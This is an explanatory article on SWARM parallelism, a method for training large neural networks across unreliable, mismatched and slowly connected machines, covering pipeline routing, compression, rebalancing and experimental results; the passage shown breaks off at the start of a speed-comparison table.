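# SWARM Parallelism: Training Large Models on Unreliable, Mismatched and Slowly Connected Machines

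## The problem SWARM parallelism was built to solve

SWARM parallelism is a method for training a neural network that is too large for any single machine. It tolerates graphics processors (GPUs) of unequal speed, ordinary internet connections and machines that drop out during training. The method splits the network into consecutive parts, places copies of each part on several machines, and sends each small piece of training data through whichever machines are available at that moment. Max Ryabinin, Tim Dettmers, Michael Diskin and Alexander Borzunov published it in July 2023 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). SWARM stands for "Stochastically Wired Adaptively Rebalanced Model Parallelism".

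### How a network trains, and how machines share the work

A neural network is a stack of layers, each consisting mostly of a large table of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training step starts with the forward pass, in which a batch of examples, such as passages of text, enters the first layer. The numbers that layer outputs, called activations, enter the second layer, and so on up to the last layer, which outputs a prediction (in a language model, usually of the next word). The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse order and computes a gradient for each parameter, which is how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Finally, the optimizer step shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, also keeps two running averages for each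 parameter, so training takes several times as much memory as the parameters alone.

Most teams that train on several machines use data parallelism. Every machine holds the same parameters, runs the forward and backward pass on its share of the batch, and averages its gradients with the others' so that all of them make the same update. In the oldest version, a central "parameter server" collects the gradients, and its connection soon becomes the bottleneck. Modern systems usually use all-reduce, an operation that gives every machine the average of all the gradients. *Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021) describes its simplest form, in which each of N machines splits its list of gradients into N chunks. The first machine collects everyone's first chunk, averages them and sends the result back, the second machine does the same with the second chunk, and so on. Each machine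 uploads about twice the size of the full list, however many machines take part.

Data parallelism speeds up training, but every machine still runs the whole network, so it does not help when the network is too large for one machine. In that case, engineers divide the model itself. One way is to split every layer across the GPUs, so that each GPU computes a slice of the layer. After each layer, all the GPUs must exchange their activations before any can continue.

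Pipeline parallelism cuts between layers instead. One machine might hold layers 1 to 6 and the next layers 7 to 12, and each such group of consecutive layers is called a pipeline stage. Data crosses the network only between stages, as activations on the forward pass and as gradients of those activations on the backward pass. Splitting the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches, keeps more than one stage busy, because the first stage can start on the second microbatch while the second stage works on the first. Stages still sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains, and this idle time is called the bubble. With p equally fast stages and m microbatches, a pass takes m + p − 1 time slots. Each stage works in only m of them, so it is idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. For four stages and four microbatches, that is 43%. Using sixteen microbatches reduces it to 16%, but GPU memory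 limits how many a stage can handle at once.

Two other techniques keep data parallelism but reduce the GPU memory it needs. In sharded data parallelism, each machine permanently stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest from the other machines just before it needs them. Offloading keeps parameters or optimizer data in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU when needed.

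### Cheap machines and what is wrong with them

Engineers developed these methods for clusters of identical machines joined by very fast links, and few universities can afford such clusters. A cheaper option is to rent preemptible instances, which are spare machines that a cloud provider may take back at any moment. *SWARM Parallelism* puts them at 2 to 10 times cheaper than dedicated ones, citing Harlap and colleagues (2017). Several laboratories can also pool the machines they already own, or a project can ask volunteers for theirs, as Folding@home has long done for protein simulations.

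Volunteers' machines are harder to train on. In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) assumed a network of thousands to a million home computers, each with a consumer GPU of 2 to 12 GB, a 100 Mb/s connection and a delay of 20 to 250 milliseconds per message. They also assumed that 5 to 20% of the machines would fail at least once a day. A year later, in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) reported what they observed when they trained a Bengali language model with 40 volunteers. The volunteers contributed 91 different devices over eight days, but for most of that time only 15 to 35 were active at once, depending on the hour, and the median device supplied about a day and a half of GPU time. They also found that in experiments with several hundred active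 volunteers, most training iterations had at least one participant with network trouble.

Anyone who trains on such machines faces slow links, unequal hardware and churn, which means that machines (called peers from here on) keep joining and leaving during a run. Renting from a cloud provider does not remove any of these problems. Each region has a limited number of preemptible instances, so a large run has to either spread over several regions, which makes the links slow, or mix GPU types.

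### Where the standard methods break down

A model with 1 billion parameters has 2 GB of gradients at 16 bits each. Sending them over a 100 Mb/s connection takes 160 seconds, and all-reduce needs roughly two such uploads from every peer. In plain data parallelism, peers can reduce this communication by averaging less often. Diskin and colleagues had each device accumulate gradients at its own pace until the whole group had worked through a very large batch, and only then exchange them, so a fast GPU contributed more examples than a slow one. Memory is the bigger problem for plain data parallelism, because every peer that computes must hold the whole model, its gradients and its optimizer data, and the weakest peers may have only a few gigabytes.

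Sharding reduces the memory each peer needs but greatly increases network traffic. With the same billion-parameter model, a peer that stores almost none of the parameters has to fetch about 2 GB for the forward pass and another 2 GB for the backward pass. At 100 Mb/s, these transfers add 320 seconds to each forward-backward pass. Accumulating gradients over a large batch does not help much, because the peer has to fetch the parameters again for every pass. Offloading avoids this traffic, but the computer needs enough ordinary memory to hold whatever is moved off the GPU, and peers that train together still have to average a full set of gradients.

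Splitting within layers suffers most from delay. If every message takes 100 milliseconds, a 48-layer network with one exchange per layer in each direction spends almost ten seconds per pass waiting, not counting the time needed to transfer the data itself.

That leaves pipeline parallelism, which sends comparatively little data over the network, and less relative to its computation as the model gets wider. But an ordinary pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage. If three stages need one second per microbatch and the fourth, on an older GPU, needs three, the pipeline finishes one microbatch every three seconds and the faster GPUs sit idle two thirds of the time. An ordinary pipeline is also fragile, because each peer holds the only copy of its layers. If a peer fails, training stops and whatever its layers had learned since the last saved checkpoint is lost. In data parallelism, every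 other peer would still have a complete copy of the model. If each peer has a 5% chance of failing on a given day, the low end of Ryabinin and Gusev's range, and failures are independent, a pipeline of 20 peers has a 64% chance of at least one failure that day. At 20% per peer, the chance rises to about 99%.

Separate remedies already existed for churn and for unequal speed. Elastic training lets machines join and leave without a restart. Asynchronous training lets each machine submit gradients whenever it has them, but these can be "stale", meaning computed from parameters that other machines have since changed. Both are usually forms of data parallelism. As the anonymous first version of *SWARM Parallelism* put it, the practical algorithms for unreliable hardware could train only models that "fit into the memory of the smallest device".

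### Three earlier attempts

SWARM came partly from researchers who had built the methods that ran into this limit. Only Learning@home, Ryabinin and Gusev's 2020 system, had escaped it. It relied on a special architecture, the mixture of experts, in which a layer consists of many small sub-networks ("experts") and a selection function picks a few for each input. Learning@home spread the experts over the volunteers' computers, so the total size of the model could grow with the number of volunteers. It found experts through a distributed hash table (DHT), a shared directory that the participants keep without a central server. If a chosen expert failed to respond, the system left it out and averaged the rest.

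The evidence for Learning@home was thin. On four GPUs with artificial delays, its throughput barely fell as the delay approached 200 milliseconds, while ordinary model parallelism slowed down badly. A test on three cloud machines in the western United States, the eastern United States and western Europe gave similar results. The learning experiments were small and used handwritten digits and a modest text dataset. The larger objection is that the method works only for mixtures of experts, so it can't train an ordinary Transformer, the standard architecture of language models. The anonymous version of *SWARM Parallelism* adds that Learning@home needed at least 1 Gb/s even in toy experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Ryabinin and Gusev report that their throughput tests used 100 to 200 Mb/s.

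The group's next two methods worked with ordinary architectures and went back to data parallelism. *Moshpit SGD* addresses a weakness of all-reduce, in which one unresponsive participant holds up everybody. It has peers average in small groups that change from round to round. For example, nine peers can be arranged in a three-by-three grid and average first along the rows and then along the columns. After two rounds all nine have the exact average, and a peer that drops out disturbs only its own group of three. In practice peers come and go, so the grid never stays complete, but Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues prove that the peers still converge on the average. Even in a simplified version that pairs peers at random, the expected squared error roughly halves each round. On preemptible instances, the method trained ALBERT-large, a compact language model, 1.5 times faster than the alternatives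 they tested.

Diskin and colleagues built DeDLOC to handle peers with unequal connections. It repeatedly solves a small optimization problem to decide which peers should compute gradients and which should use their bandwidth for averaging. On 16 identical GPUs, cutting the connections from 25 Gb/s to between 50 and 200 Mb/s made training about 2.5 times slower. Turning on the balancing and adding four helper machines without GPUs and eight part-time peers brought training back to 74% of its speed on the fast network. The Bengali model, also trained with DeDLOC, finished 1.8 times as fast as a baseline on eight data-centre GPUs and did about as well as a much larger multilingual model on two language tasks.

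But the Bengali model had only 17 million parameters. Its architecture, ALBERT, uses one set of parameters for many layers, which keeps the gradients to about 34 MB at 16 bits. Sending them at 100 Mb/s takes under three seconds, compared with 160 seconds for the billion-parameter model. The Bengali run is good evidence that strangers' computers can train a model together, but little evidence about whether they can train one too large for any of them to hold. Later work has not removed this restriction from data parallelism. DiLoCo, a newer method in which machines average only once in many steps, greatly reduces traffic but still needs a full copy of the model on every node. *DiLoCo-SWARM* (Senghaas, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines DiLoCo's infrequent averaging with SWARM's division of the model.

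By 2021, the group had one method for spreading a large model over unreliable machines, which worked for only one type of architecture, and two methods that could train any architecture as long as the model was small. SWARM was their attempt to train large models of any architecture on such machines. It starts from the pipeline because of its low network traffic, but replaces the fixed chain with several interchangeable peers at each stage. It is built on Hivemind, an open-source library for training over the internet that grew out of Learning@home's code and that Diskin and colleagues had already used for their averaging.

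Volunteers may also send false results on purpose, a problem SWARM was not built to solve. Ryabinin and Gusev had warned in 2020 that a single peer returning garbage could spoil the output of the whole network. The group addressed sabotage in a separate protocol, *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, which Yandex Research lists with SWARM among its distributed ML publications.

### Publication

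"SWARM Parallelism" was first submitted, anonymously, to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) for 2022. It appeared on the preprint server arXiv, with its authors named, on 27 January 2023, was revised on 29 June, and was presented at ICML in July. The main reported result changed between versions. The ICLR submission reports a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on preemptible T4s (small data-centre GPUs) with less than 400 Mb/s of network throughput. In the published abstract, the model has 1 billion parameters and the network less than 200 Mb/s. Both versions describe the model as equivalent to about 13 billion parameters "before sharing", because it reuses each set of parameters for several layers, much as ALBERT does. The 2023 abstract also mentions a comparison with existing large-scale training methods, which the earlier one did not.

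## Why wider models need less network per unit of computation

A pipeline's traffic shrinks relative to its computation as the model gets wider. Width is the number of values that represent each token (a word or part of a word) as it passes between layers. *SWARM Parallelism* calls this the "square-cube law", after the principle in physics that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area.

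### Deriving the law

The derivation uses a simplified pipeline in which each stage holds one n × n matrix of parameters. The data is also an n × n matrix, with n examples of n numbers each. Each stage multiplies the data by its parameters and sends the product to the next stage.

The product has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications, so the stage performs n³ multiplications and sends n² numbers, or n multiplications per number sent. If n doubles, computation grows eightfold and traffic fourfold. Some algorithms multiply matrices in fewer than n³ steps, but GPU software uses them only for very large matrices, and the number of steps in every known algorithm still grows faster than n².

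In this toy model the number of examples grows with the width, which real training doesn't require. With a fixed number of examples B, a stage performs Bn² multiplications and sends Bn numbers, which is still n multiplications per number sent.

For a Transformer, let B be the number of sequences in a microbatch, L the number of tokens in each sequence and H the width. Ignoring constant factors, the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, need BLH² operations, and attention, which compares each token with the others in its sequence, needs BL²H. The stage sends BLH numbers, so the feedforward layers do H operations per number sent and attention does L. Only the feedforward part therefore gains from extra width, but it usually accounts for most of the computation. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on training an 8.6-billion-parameter model over the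 internet, estimates that the attention comparisons need about L/(12H) times as much computation as everything else in a layer. For 512 tokens at a width of 768, that is 6%.

### How long the GPUs sat idle

SWARM's developers tested the law on 12 servers, each with one V100 (a data-centre GPU) and one Transformer layer. They limited the connections to 500 Mb/s in each direction and sent one 512-token sequence through at a time. They used the widths of BERT-base (768), a larger BERT-style model (4,096) and GPT-3 (12,288).

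| Width | Operations per layer | Numbers in one set of activations | Operations per number | GPU utilization, no added delay | GPU utilization, 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.39 million | 56,000 | 18.0% | 2.78% |
| 4,096 | 6.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 million | 296,000 | 32.1% | 14.9% |
| 12,288 | 5.5 × 10¹² | 6.3 million | 874,000 | 82.1% | 60.2% |

From the narrowest to the widest model, computation grows about 250-fold, while the data sent over the network grows only 16-fold. The operation counts include the backward pass, but the data counts include only the activations sent in the forward pass. The backward pass returns an equal number of gradients, so counting them too would halve the operations per number sent at every width without changing the ratios between widths.

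"Utilization" here means the share of time the GPU spends running the model, however efficiently. At 82% utilization, the pipeline runs at about 0.82 of the speed it would reach on an infinitely fast network. Reports on large clusters often use the same word for the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a run reaches, which is a much stricter measure. In the first stage of the Agora run, for example, the GPUs were busy 87% of the time but reached 39% of their peak speed.

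If waiting for the network were the only cause of idleness and nothing overlapped, the ratio of busy to idle time would grow in proportion to width. In the experiment, the ratio rose from 0.22 to 0.47 to 4.6 as width increased, about 21-fold overall against a predicted 16-fold. The first increase in width should have raised it fivefold but only doubled it. The experiment therefore supports the law's prediction that the ratio rises with width better than it supports the predicted size of the rise. Some deviation is expected, because GPUs process large matrices more efficiently than small ones and the software carries out some transfers while the GPU computes.

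Network delay hurts narrow models most, because their smaller messages are delayed as long as larger ones. With round trips of 100 milliseconds, roughly the delay between continents, the narrowest model keeps 15% of its earlier utilization and the widest keeps 73%. Even with 200-millisecond round trips, GPUs running a model as wide as GPT-3 are busy 48.5% of the time.

A fourth configuration kept its GPUs busier than the one with GPT-3's width, although its layers were only a third as wide. It had three layers of width 4,096 on each server and sent activations at 8 bits per number. Its GPUs were busy 89.5% of the time with no added delay and 71.5% of the time with 100 milliseconds of added delay. Extra layers on each server add computation without adding network traffic, and using fewer bits per number reduces that traffic.

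### Where width does not help

Total traffic still rises with width. At 16 bits per number, the activations for 512 tokens take up 6 Mbit at a width of 768 and 101 Mbit at 12,288. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts typical consumer upload speed at around 60 Mbit/s, so uploading the larger set would take about 1.7 seconds.

The law also covers only the traffic between stages. Peers within a stage must average their gradients, which takes one number per parameter, so this traffic grows with the square of the width, as the computation does. A layer of any width performs about six operations per parameter for each token, so the ratio of computation to averaging traffic depends only on how many tokens the peers process between rounds of averaging. It therefore improves with larger batches but not with wider layers. Avraham and colleagues put one layer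 of width 5,120 at about 310 million parameters, or 10 Gbit at 32 bits each, which takes close to a minute to send at 200 Mb/s. SWARM's 400-GPU run reduced this traffic by sharing parameters between layers, and the Agora run did so by averaging a small part of the weights at a time.

Faster GPUs need faster links because they finish each microbatch sooner, which leaves less time to transfer data during computation. SWARM's developers estimated that, with 8-bit activations and shared layers, a T4 needs 318 Mb/s of upload and 398 Mb/s of download to stay fully busy, while an A100 needs 436 and 545 Mb/s. Averaging and other overheads add roughly 100 Mb/s in total. The A100 figures are probably too low, since the A100s in that test reached only two thirds of their best-case throughput, while the T4s reached 92%.

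Increasing the microbatch size B doesn't change the ratio of computation to network traffic, because both grow in proportion to B. It does spread the fixed delay of each transfer over more work, as far as GPU memory allows. Longer sequences help a little, because the extra attention comparisons happen within a stage and add no network traffic.

Memory also limits how wide a model can be. One layer at GPT-3's width has 1.81 billion parameters, which take 3.6 GB at 16 bits. With 16-bit gradients and Adam's two running averages at 32 bits, the total is about 22 GB. Without offloading, volunteers' cards of 2 to 12 GB can't hold a single layer at this width, where the law helps most.

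In theory, the same principle applies to splitting each layer across several GPUs, but *SWARM Parallelism* estimates that at 500 Mb/s this would be practical only for layers with more than 2¹⁶ (65,536) units, over five times GPT-3's width.

### Compressing what the stages send

Compression reduces traffic by the same factor at every width, so a given model can run on a slower network. It doesn't change how the ratio of computation to traffic grows with width. *SWARM Parallelism* compares three compression methods.

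Quantization to 8 bits splits the activations into blocks, stores a scale for each block and rounds every number to one of 256 levels. This halves the traffic compared with 16 bits. A bottleneck layer multiplies a stage's output by a learned matrix that reduces, say, 1,024 numbers to 512, and the next stage expands them again with a second learned matrix. Maxout splits the numbers into small groups and sends only the largest in each group, and the next stage restores the full width with a learned matrix. Each method adds at most about 1% to the computation.

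The developers used perplexity to measure how much compression worsened the model's predictions. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty as the model's prediction, so lower is better. They first trained a language model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with two stages and twofold compression. After 286,000 steps, the uncompressed model had a perplexity of 21.02, against 21.13 with 8-bit quantization, 21.76 with the bottleneck and 21.83 with maxout. To reach a training perplexity of 22, the bottleneck needed 26% more steps than the uncompressed model and maxout needed 28% more, while quantization needed no extra steps.

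A second test used a 253-million-parameter model and web text, and varied both the compression and the number of stages:

| Method | Compression | Perplexity with 2 stages | Perplexity with 4 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| 8-bit quantization | 2× | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| Bottleneck | 2× | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| Maxout | 2× | 19.6 | 21.4 |
| Bottleneck | 4× | 21.6 | 28.9 |
| Maxout | 4× | 20.5 | 21.3 |

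The bottleneck does not harm the model when there are two stages, with one boundary between them, and twofold compression. With four stages, and so three boundaries, and fourfold compression, it severely degrades the model. Maxout does less damage, and quantization does no visible damage in either arrangement.

Twofold maxout saves time only on a slow network. If it needs 28% more steps and halves communication time, it shortens training only when communication takes up more than about 44% of each step without maxout. Quantization reduces traffic by as much without the extra steps, so maxout and the bottleneck are mainly useful in addition to it. SWARM's developers used quantization alone in their large run.

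Compression errors build up along the pipeline because each stage computes on the distorted output of the one before. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that in data parallelism, the machines compress their gradients independently, so the errors can partly cancel when the gradients are averaged. A pipeline doesn't average between stages, so methods that shrink gradients a hundredfold don't carry over to activations.

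### Subspace networks

Pluralis Research, the company that later built Agora, found a way around this problem. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) restricts the model so that its activations are compressible from the start, instead of compressing whatever activations the model produces.

The method relies on each Transformer layer adding its result to its input. A token's activations at any depth are therefore its embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network) plus everything the layers have added so far. Each addition comes from an output matrix. If the rows of all these matrices lie in one shared subspace with k dimensions, the sum of the additions lies there too, so k numbers describe it completely.

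Each stage computes Z = (X − E)U, where X is the activations, E is the embedding and the columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. It sends only Z. The receiving stage uses the token's identity to look up E in its own table, then restores X = ZUᵀ + E. Gradients travel back in the same compressed form. At a width of 4,096 with k = 40, traffic falls about a hundredfold.

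Two refinements loosen the restriction. Most of the embedding table is fixed and can use the full width, so only its trainable part has to lie in the subspace. Every 500 steps or so, the method also turns the subspace slightly towards the gradients that fall outside it. The restriction may be tolerable because even in ordinary training the output matrices drift towards a small number of dominant directions.

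With hundredfold compression, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model over simulated 80 Mb/s links at 592 tokens per second, compared with 603 for the uncompressed model at 100 Gb/s. Conventional methods failed to converge at the same compression. Without compression, the slow links allowed only 36 tokens per second. The uncompressed figures also fit the square-cube law's logic, since a link 1,250 times slower made training only about 17 times slower. The group also trained a compressed 8-billion-parameter model on GPUs in four regions, with links of 60 to 350 Mb/s, and matched the speed of a cluster in one region. The uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

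The paper also describes one experiment as a direct validation of the square-cube law. Putting two layers on each GPU instead of one slightly narrowed the gap between slow and fast networks. This confirms that more computation per stage helps. But the width stayed the same and the GPUs were a faster type, so the experiment tests the effect of width only indirectly.

Studies disagree on whether the restriction harms the model. The transfer loses nothing, but a restricted model might still learn less from the same data. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a 640-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens and got a perplexity of 12.53, against 12.61 without compression. Janson and colleagues found clear harm at a similar size. Their 500-million-parameter subspace network, compressed only sixfold and split into four stages, ended with a loss of 3.09, against 2.84 without compression. Its perplexity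 was therefore 28% higher. Across their models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters, subspace networks had a loss 8 to 15% higher than uncompressed models. Their own method, in which each boundary learns its own subspace, stayed within about 2% of the uncompressed loss.

Both groups were testing their own method, and they used different optimizers. Janson and colleagues trained their uncompressed models mainly with Muon, a newer optimizer, whereas Ramasinghe and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026), in *ResBM*, found that Muon spreads a model's activations over more directions, which leaves less to compress. Subspace networks may therefore seem to lose more model quality when compared with Muon than with AdamW. *ResBM* reports 128-fold compression without significant loss, also compared with AdamW. Its method uses learned layers on either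 side of each boundary, much like SWARM's bottleneck, but keeps a narrow direct path through them for the values that the network passes on unchanged.

### What happens as models grow

At Agora's width of 5,120, with sequences of 4,096 tokens, one set of activations is 671 Mbit at 32 bits per number and takes 3.4 seconds to send at 200 Mb/s. Subspace compression cuts this about a hundredfold, to 7 Mbit, which takes about 34 milliseconds. Agora builds the subspace restriction into the output matrices, so they store only k columns. This makes the transfer exact, but a model with the shape of a 12-billion-parameter Transformer then has only 8.6 billion trainable parameters.

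Avraham and colleagues restate the square-cube law for such a system. If a stage with L_s layers of width d processes n tokens and compresses its output by a factor of c, it performs on the order of n·L_s·d² operations and sends n·d/c numbers. The ratio of computation to communication is therefore of order L_s·d·c. Doubling the width, the number of layers or the compression factor halves the bandwidth the stage needs per unit of computation. Compression may also improve with model size. A 1-billion-parameter model of width 2,048 used k = 40, and the 8.6-billion-parameter model, 2.5 times as wide, needed a k of only about 51. Avraham and colleagues decline to infer a scaling law from two models.

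Once compression has made the messages small, delay matters more than bandwidth. All contributors to the Agora run had at least 200 Mb/s, and bandwidth above that did not increase throughput. Throughput was 98 batches a minute in the group with the shortest delays and 58 in the group with the longest, although the GPU types also differed between these groups. Wider layers also reduce the effect of delay, because they take longer to compute while the round-trip time stays the same.

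Designers usually make models deeper as they make them wider. If the number of stages stays the same, the number of layers per stage, L_s, grows along with the width d, and the ratio of computation to communication improves with d². But GPU memory limits how many layers a stage can hold, so larger models eventually need more stages. The ratio then improves only with d, and each added stage adds a round trip for every microbatch, because in Agora a microbatch returns to a coordinating process, the trainer, before going to the next stage. More trainers can keep the GPUs busy during these waits, but each one adds to the distributed hash table, which slows down disproportionately as it grows.

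## How SWARM routes microbatches and moves peers between stages

SWARM keeps several copies of every pipeline stage. For each microbatch, a process called a trainer chooses which copies will handle it. A trainer holds no parameters and needs no GPU, so one machine can run several trainers alongside its peer.

### Choosing a peer for each microbatch

A trainer first looks up in the distributed hash table (DHT) which peers currently serve each stage. It ranks the peers of a stage by the total processing time it has assigned to each so far, sends the microbatch to the peer with the lowest total, and immediately adds that peer's estimated response time to the total. When the result comes back, the trainer measures the actual response time Δt and updates its estimate:

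new estimate = γ·Δt + (1 − γ)·old estimate

SWARM's large run used γ = 0.1. If a peer slows from 1 second to 2, the estimate of its response time is 1.1 seconds after one response and about 1.65 after ten. The trainer then chooses a peer for the next stage in the same way.

Suppose peer A takes 1 second per microbatch and peer B takes 2, both totals start at zero, and A wins ties. The first microbatch goes to A (total 1), the second to B (total 2) and the third to A (total 2). The fourth goes to A (total 3), the fifth to B (total 4) and the sixth to A (total 4). Each peer now has four seconds of work, and A has received four of the six microbatches. A keeps receiving two of every three as long as the speeds stay the same.

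Under this rule, which appears in the published version of *SWARM Parallelism*, routes vary because response times vary and each trainer chooses independently. The response time includes network transfer and any wait in the peer's queue, so trainers send more work to nearby peers and less to overloaded ones. Two trainers in different cloud regions can therefore rank the same peers differently. The rule contains no random draw, although the S in SWARM stands for "stochastically". In the anonymous first version of the paper, peers sent their activations to random peers in the next stage.

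If a peer returns an error or does not answer in time, the trainer bans it by setting its total to infinity, then picks another peer for the same stage. The failure wastes the waiting time and one stage's computation, but not the results of earlier stages. The ban ends when the peer next announces itself in the DHT, which peers do every few minutes.

The published pseudocode would overload new and returning peers if implemented literally. Such a peer starts with a small fixed total, while other peers' totals may have grown to thousands of seconds. The trainer would then send it every microbatch for its stage until its total caught up. An implementation could avoid this by starting these peers near the lowest current total.

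Peers need more than one microbatch in circulation to stay busy. Suppose a model has three stages with one peer each, and every stage takes 1 second of computation and half a second of network travel. A forward pass takes 4.5 seconds, so a single microbatch would keep each GPU busy only 22% of the time, and the pipeline needs about five microbatches at once. Each peer keeps a queue of microbatches so it can continue working when the network briefly slows down.

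### From microbatches to an update

In the backward pass, each peer computes the gradient for its inputs, which the previous stage needs, and adds the gradient for its own parameters to a running sum. To save memory, it uses activation checkpointing, keeping only the stage's inputs from the forward pass and recomputing the intermediate activations when the gradient arrives.

Parameters stay fixed until the peers have together processed the whole batch. The peers in each stage then average their gradients by all-reduce, and each performs the same optimizer step. Fast peers process more examples than slow ones, so the average has to weight each peer's gradient by its number of examples. If peer A has processed four microbatches and peer B two, A's mean gradient gets a weight of two thirds and B's gets one third.

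A new peer downloads the current parameters, optimizer state and step number from peers already serving its stage. If a peer disconnects before gradient averaging, its accumulated gradients are lost, and the remaining peers process more examples until the batch is complete.

Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working peer and at least one trainer is running. This makes SWARM much less fragile than an ordinary pipeline. Suppose there are 20 stages and each peer has a 5% chance of failing in a day. Even if failed peers are not replaced, the chance that some stage loses all its peers that day is 64% with one peer per stage and about 0.25% with three. If each peer's chance of failing is 20%, the figure with three peers per stage is about 15%. These figures assume that peers fail independently, which is not the case when a cloud provider takes back many machines at once.

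### Moving peers between stages

Routing can share work among the peers in a stage, but it can't make up for a shortage of peers there. If 36 equal peers are divided into stages of 12, 12, 8 and 4, the four-peer stage limits the speed of the whole pipeline. With nine peers in each stage, the pipeline would run 2.25 times as fast.

SWARM therefore moves peers while training continues. Every T seconds, each peer writes the length of its queue to the DHT. It then reads the lengths that the other peers have written and adds them up by stage:

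| Stage | Queue lengths of its peers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 4, B: 5, C: 3 | 12 |
| 2 | D: 9, E: 11 | 20 |
| 3 | F: 1, G: 0, H: 2 | 3 |

In this invented example, stage 3 has the least waiting work and stage 2 has the most. G has the shortest queue in stage 3, so it leaves, downloads the state of stage 2 from D or E, and starts serving that stage. All peers apply the same rule to the same numbers, so no coordinator has to tell G to move. If a peer reports too late, the others leave it out of that round. New peers choose their first stage in the same way. A stage that needs more computation ends up with more peers because its queues grow longer.

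The published procedure moves one peer per round, whatever the size of the imbalance. It also doesn't check that the least loaded stage has more than one peer. If that stage had only one, moving that peer would leave the stage with no working copy, so a real system needs a safeguard.

How long a move takes depends on the size of the stage. In SWARM's large run, the 16 layers of a stage shared one set of about 201 million parameters. At 32 bits per number, these parameters and their Adam-style running averages take up 2.4 GB, which takes about a minute and a half to download at 200 Mb/s. Without sharing, 16 such layers would take about 26 minutes, several times the 300 seconds the developers used for T.

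### How rebalancing performed in simulation

SWARM's developers tested rebalancing by simulating a four-stage pipeline, using a 32-hour record of the number of active GPUs in their large run on preemptible T4s. When the number fell, the simulation removed peers from randomly chosen stages. The developers averaged ten simulations and compared the results with an ideal strategy that always reaches the highest possible throughput.

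| Rebalancing | Whole period | First hour | Last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 99.0% | 45.4% |
| Every 300 seconds | 95.8% | 99.4% | 88.9% |
| Every 60 seconds | 97.6% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

Imbalance accumulates, so the average over the whole period understates how much rebalancing helps in long runs. By the last hour, a pipeline without rebalancing ran at less than half the ideal speed, while the rebalanced ones ran at about nine tenths of it. The pipeline without rebalancing was faster about 4.5% of the time, because the peers that left happened to be in stages with more peers than they needed.

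Rebalancing every 60 seconds instead of every 300 gained only 1.8 percentage points overall and made peers use the DHT five times as often. The gain could be even smaller in practice. *SWARM Parallelism* does not mention download time when describing the simulation, and a 90-second download would outlast a 60-second interval. According to the code's README, which already cites the ICML proceedings, the release does not yet include rebalancing.

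The developers repeated the simulation with 8, 16 and 32 stages, increasing the number of peers to match. Throughput fell as the number of stages grew, with and without rebalancing, though the rebalanced pipeline recovered over time and stayed faster overall. Throughput fell because the weakest stage limits the speed of the whole pipeline, and a longer pipeline is more likely to contain a very weak stage. If every stage starts with ten peers and each peer has a 20% chance of leaving, the chance that at least one stage loses half or more of its peers is about 12% with four stages and 66% with 32. Moving one peer per round also repairs a smaller share of the damage in a larger pipeline. The developers suggest moving several peers at once as an extension.

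### Why the route does not change the update

All peers in a stage hold identical parameters while they process a batch, so a microbatch produces the same gradient whichever peers it passes through. The sum of the gradients also doesn't depend on their order of arrival. *SWARM Parallelism* concludes that the method makes the same updates as ordinary synchronous training and needs the same number of steps. A peer that misses an update must reload its state from its neighbours before contributing again, which keeps stale gradients out of the average.

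To check this, they trained ALBERT-large in four SWARM stages. Its loss at each step matched that of ordinary data parallelism to within the variation between random seeds.

The exception is an optional technique called delayed parameter updates, in which peers start the next batch while the optimizer step for the previous one is still running. For plain gradient descent with step size η, the ordinary update is

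θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g(θ(t)),

where θ(t) stands for the parameters at step t and g for the gradient. With delayed updates it becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g(θ(t−1)),

so each gradient comes from parameters that are one step old. SWARM's developers cite theory and experiments in which this delay barely affected learning, and a user who wants strict equivalence can switch it off.

The equivalence is also approximate in practice because compressing activations changes the gradients slightly. In addition, SWARM does not track the order of examples within a batch, so when a peer disappears, the others may replace its lost gradients with gradients from different examples. If the examples are drawn independently from the same data, the replacement gradients have the same expected value, but the update is not numerically identical to that of an undisturbed run.

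Synchronous updates also slow training because some peers must wait for the others at the end of every batch. With large batches, this wait is a smaller share of the total training time. *Exploring Asynchronism in SWARM Parallelism* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that peers update their own copies and average them only periodically. Zuo and colleagues report higher throughput without worse convergence, but their variant loses the equivalence.

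### Speed against ordinary pipelines and offloading

"SWARM Parallelism" compares SWARM's speed with that of two ordinary pipeline schedules, GPipe and 1F1B, and of ZeRO-Offload, which combines data parallelism with offloading. GPipe completes the forward pass for all microbatches before it starts the backward pass. 1F1B ("one forward, one backward") alternates between the two, so each stage stores fewer activations.

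The test used 16 identical, reliable machines with V100 GPUs and 500 Mb/s connections. These conditions favour the older systems, which cannot handle peers joining and leaving. The table shows how many minutes each system took to process 6,250 sequences of 512 tokens, first with no added delay and then with about 100 milliseconds added.

| Model | SWARM | GPipe | 1F1B | ZeRO-Offload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
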